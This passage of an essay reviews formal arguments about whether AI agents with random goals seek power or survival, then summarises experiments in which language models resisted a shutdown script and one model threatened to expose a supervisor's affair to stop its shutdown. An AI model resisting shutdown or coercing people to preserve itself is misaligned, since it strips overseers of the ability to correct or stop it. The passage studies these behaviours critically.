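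Krakovna and Kramar list their assumptions as topics for future research. Besides those above, they assume that the agent learns a goal at all and that the environment has finitely many states and actions. Broad training would most weaken the assumption that no training state is reachable, because fewer situations would be entirely new to the agent.

### Options that power does not rank

Considerations of power may not predict an agent's choice even if its goals are random. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Christian Tarsney models an expected-utility maximiser whose utilities come from a distribution that stays the same when outcomes are relabelled. He also assumes that the distribution rules out no range of utilities and almost never gives all outcomes the same utility. In this model, an agent has more power if it can choose from a larger set of lotteries over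 outcomes.

If one choice leaves open every lottery that another does, and more, the agent is then more likely to make it. Tarsney applies this to survival by assuming, for simplicity, that a surviving agent could do nothing and get the same results as if it were dead. But most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and he proves that no complete ranking of options by power, or by anything else, always predicts which one the agent is more likely to choose.

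His proof compares two choices over ten outcomes. The first lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 25%, leaving the others equally likely at about 8% each. If nine outcomes have utility 1 and one has utility 0, ruling out the bad outcome gives an expected utility of 1, against 0.92 for raising a good one. If only one outcome has utility 1, raising its probability gives 0.25, against 0.11 for ruling out another. Relabelling the outcomes changes neither result, so every variant in the first orbit, where nine outcomes satisfy the agent, favours ruling out, and every variant in the second, where only one does, favours raising.

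Tarsney makes an exception for agents that could gain absolute or nearly absolute power. An agent that can bring about any outcome can do at least as well as it could in any other position, so most expected-utility maximisers would want that much power unless gaining it required large sacrifices or their prospects were already very good. He expects power to be a much weaker predictor of agents' choices in a world with many competing agents, where none can hope for such control.

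This exception is weaker for a maximin agent. Suppose there are three outcomes and three rewards, and each outcome scores 10 on its own reward and 0 on the other two. The agent can already choose any lottery that gives each outcome a probability between 20% and 50%. Its best choice is to make all three equally likely, which gives an expected score of about 3.3 on each reward. No lottery can raise the lowest expected score above that, because the three expected scores always add up to 10. Complete control over the outcomes therefore wouldn't help this agent, but it would help an agent with a single utility function unless all outcomes had the same utility.

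Gallow also starts from random desires, but is more sceptical. He finds that instrumental rationality biases an agent towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires and offer more choices later. He finds no bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, technological innovation or acquiring resources, and says we should not think it more likely than not that an agent will choose in ways that promote them. Like Thorstad, he distinguishes what would be useful to have from what is rational to pursue. For example, being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he cares more about the time it would take.

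The biases can conflict. In an online discussion of his draft *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow explains that an agent is somewhat biased towards plans that keep more choices open, because there are more such plans, but somewhat biased against them because they leave more to chance. He says he has no idea which bias would be stronger in the case under discussion. In the earlier example of Pac-Man choosing between a certain ghost and two lotteries, most variants favoured the certain ghost.

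*The Veto Variable* (2026) answers Gallow by deriving an incentive from premises about an agent's persistence, without assuming any distribution over goals. This avoids the question of which goals are likely but gives no estimate of how strong the incentive is. The paper concedes that "direction without magnitude yields an incentive, not a prediction".

### Shutdown experiments with language models

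Experiments can measure the strength of an incentive directly. Thorstad reviews a study in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems. Each model ran a command to get the next problem. Partway through, the researchers told the model that running the command again would start a script that shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

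These models had a task to finish and, at first, no instruction to accept shutdown. Adding one gave them a second objective.

| Instruction about shutdown | GPT-5 | o3 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply with shutdown | 0% | 2% | 72% |
| Comply even if it interferes with the task | – | – | 67% |
| Shutdown takes priority over every other instruction | – | – | 2% |

The table gives the resistance rates that Thorstad reports. Grok 4's rate changed little when a second objective was added, until that objective had explicit priority over the first. This is similar to how an agent with strictly ranked objectives would behave, though the models were following prompts and the researchers did not train them on ranked rewards.

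Thorstad doubts that the study supports predictions about catastrophe. It covers one task that could do no significant harm, and most of the resistance that remained after the instructions came from one model. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of DeepMind's interpretability team, found in 2025 that telling three leading models how to shut themselves down eliminated the resistance. Telling the models that the shutdown would erase them and replace them with a more capable system also eliminated it. This is hard to explain if the models were resisting to survive, and it suggests that unclear instructions caused much of the resistance.

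In another experiment that Thorstad describes, Claude 4 learned from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Both experiments show how particular models behave with particular instructions, but they don't vary the training rewards, so they don't measure how often relabelled goals would lead to the same behaviour. To measure that, researchers would have to train the same kind of agent on many relabelled reward tables, once with a shutdown penalty that moves with the other scores and once with a fixed one, and count how often each agent stays on.
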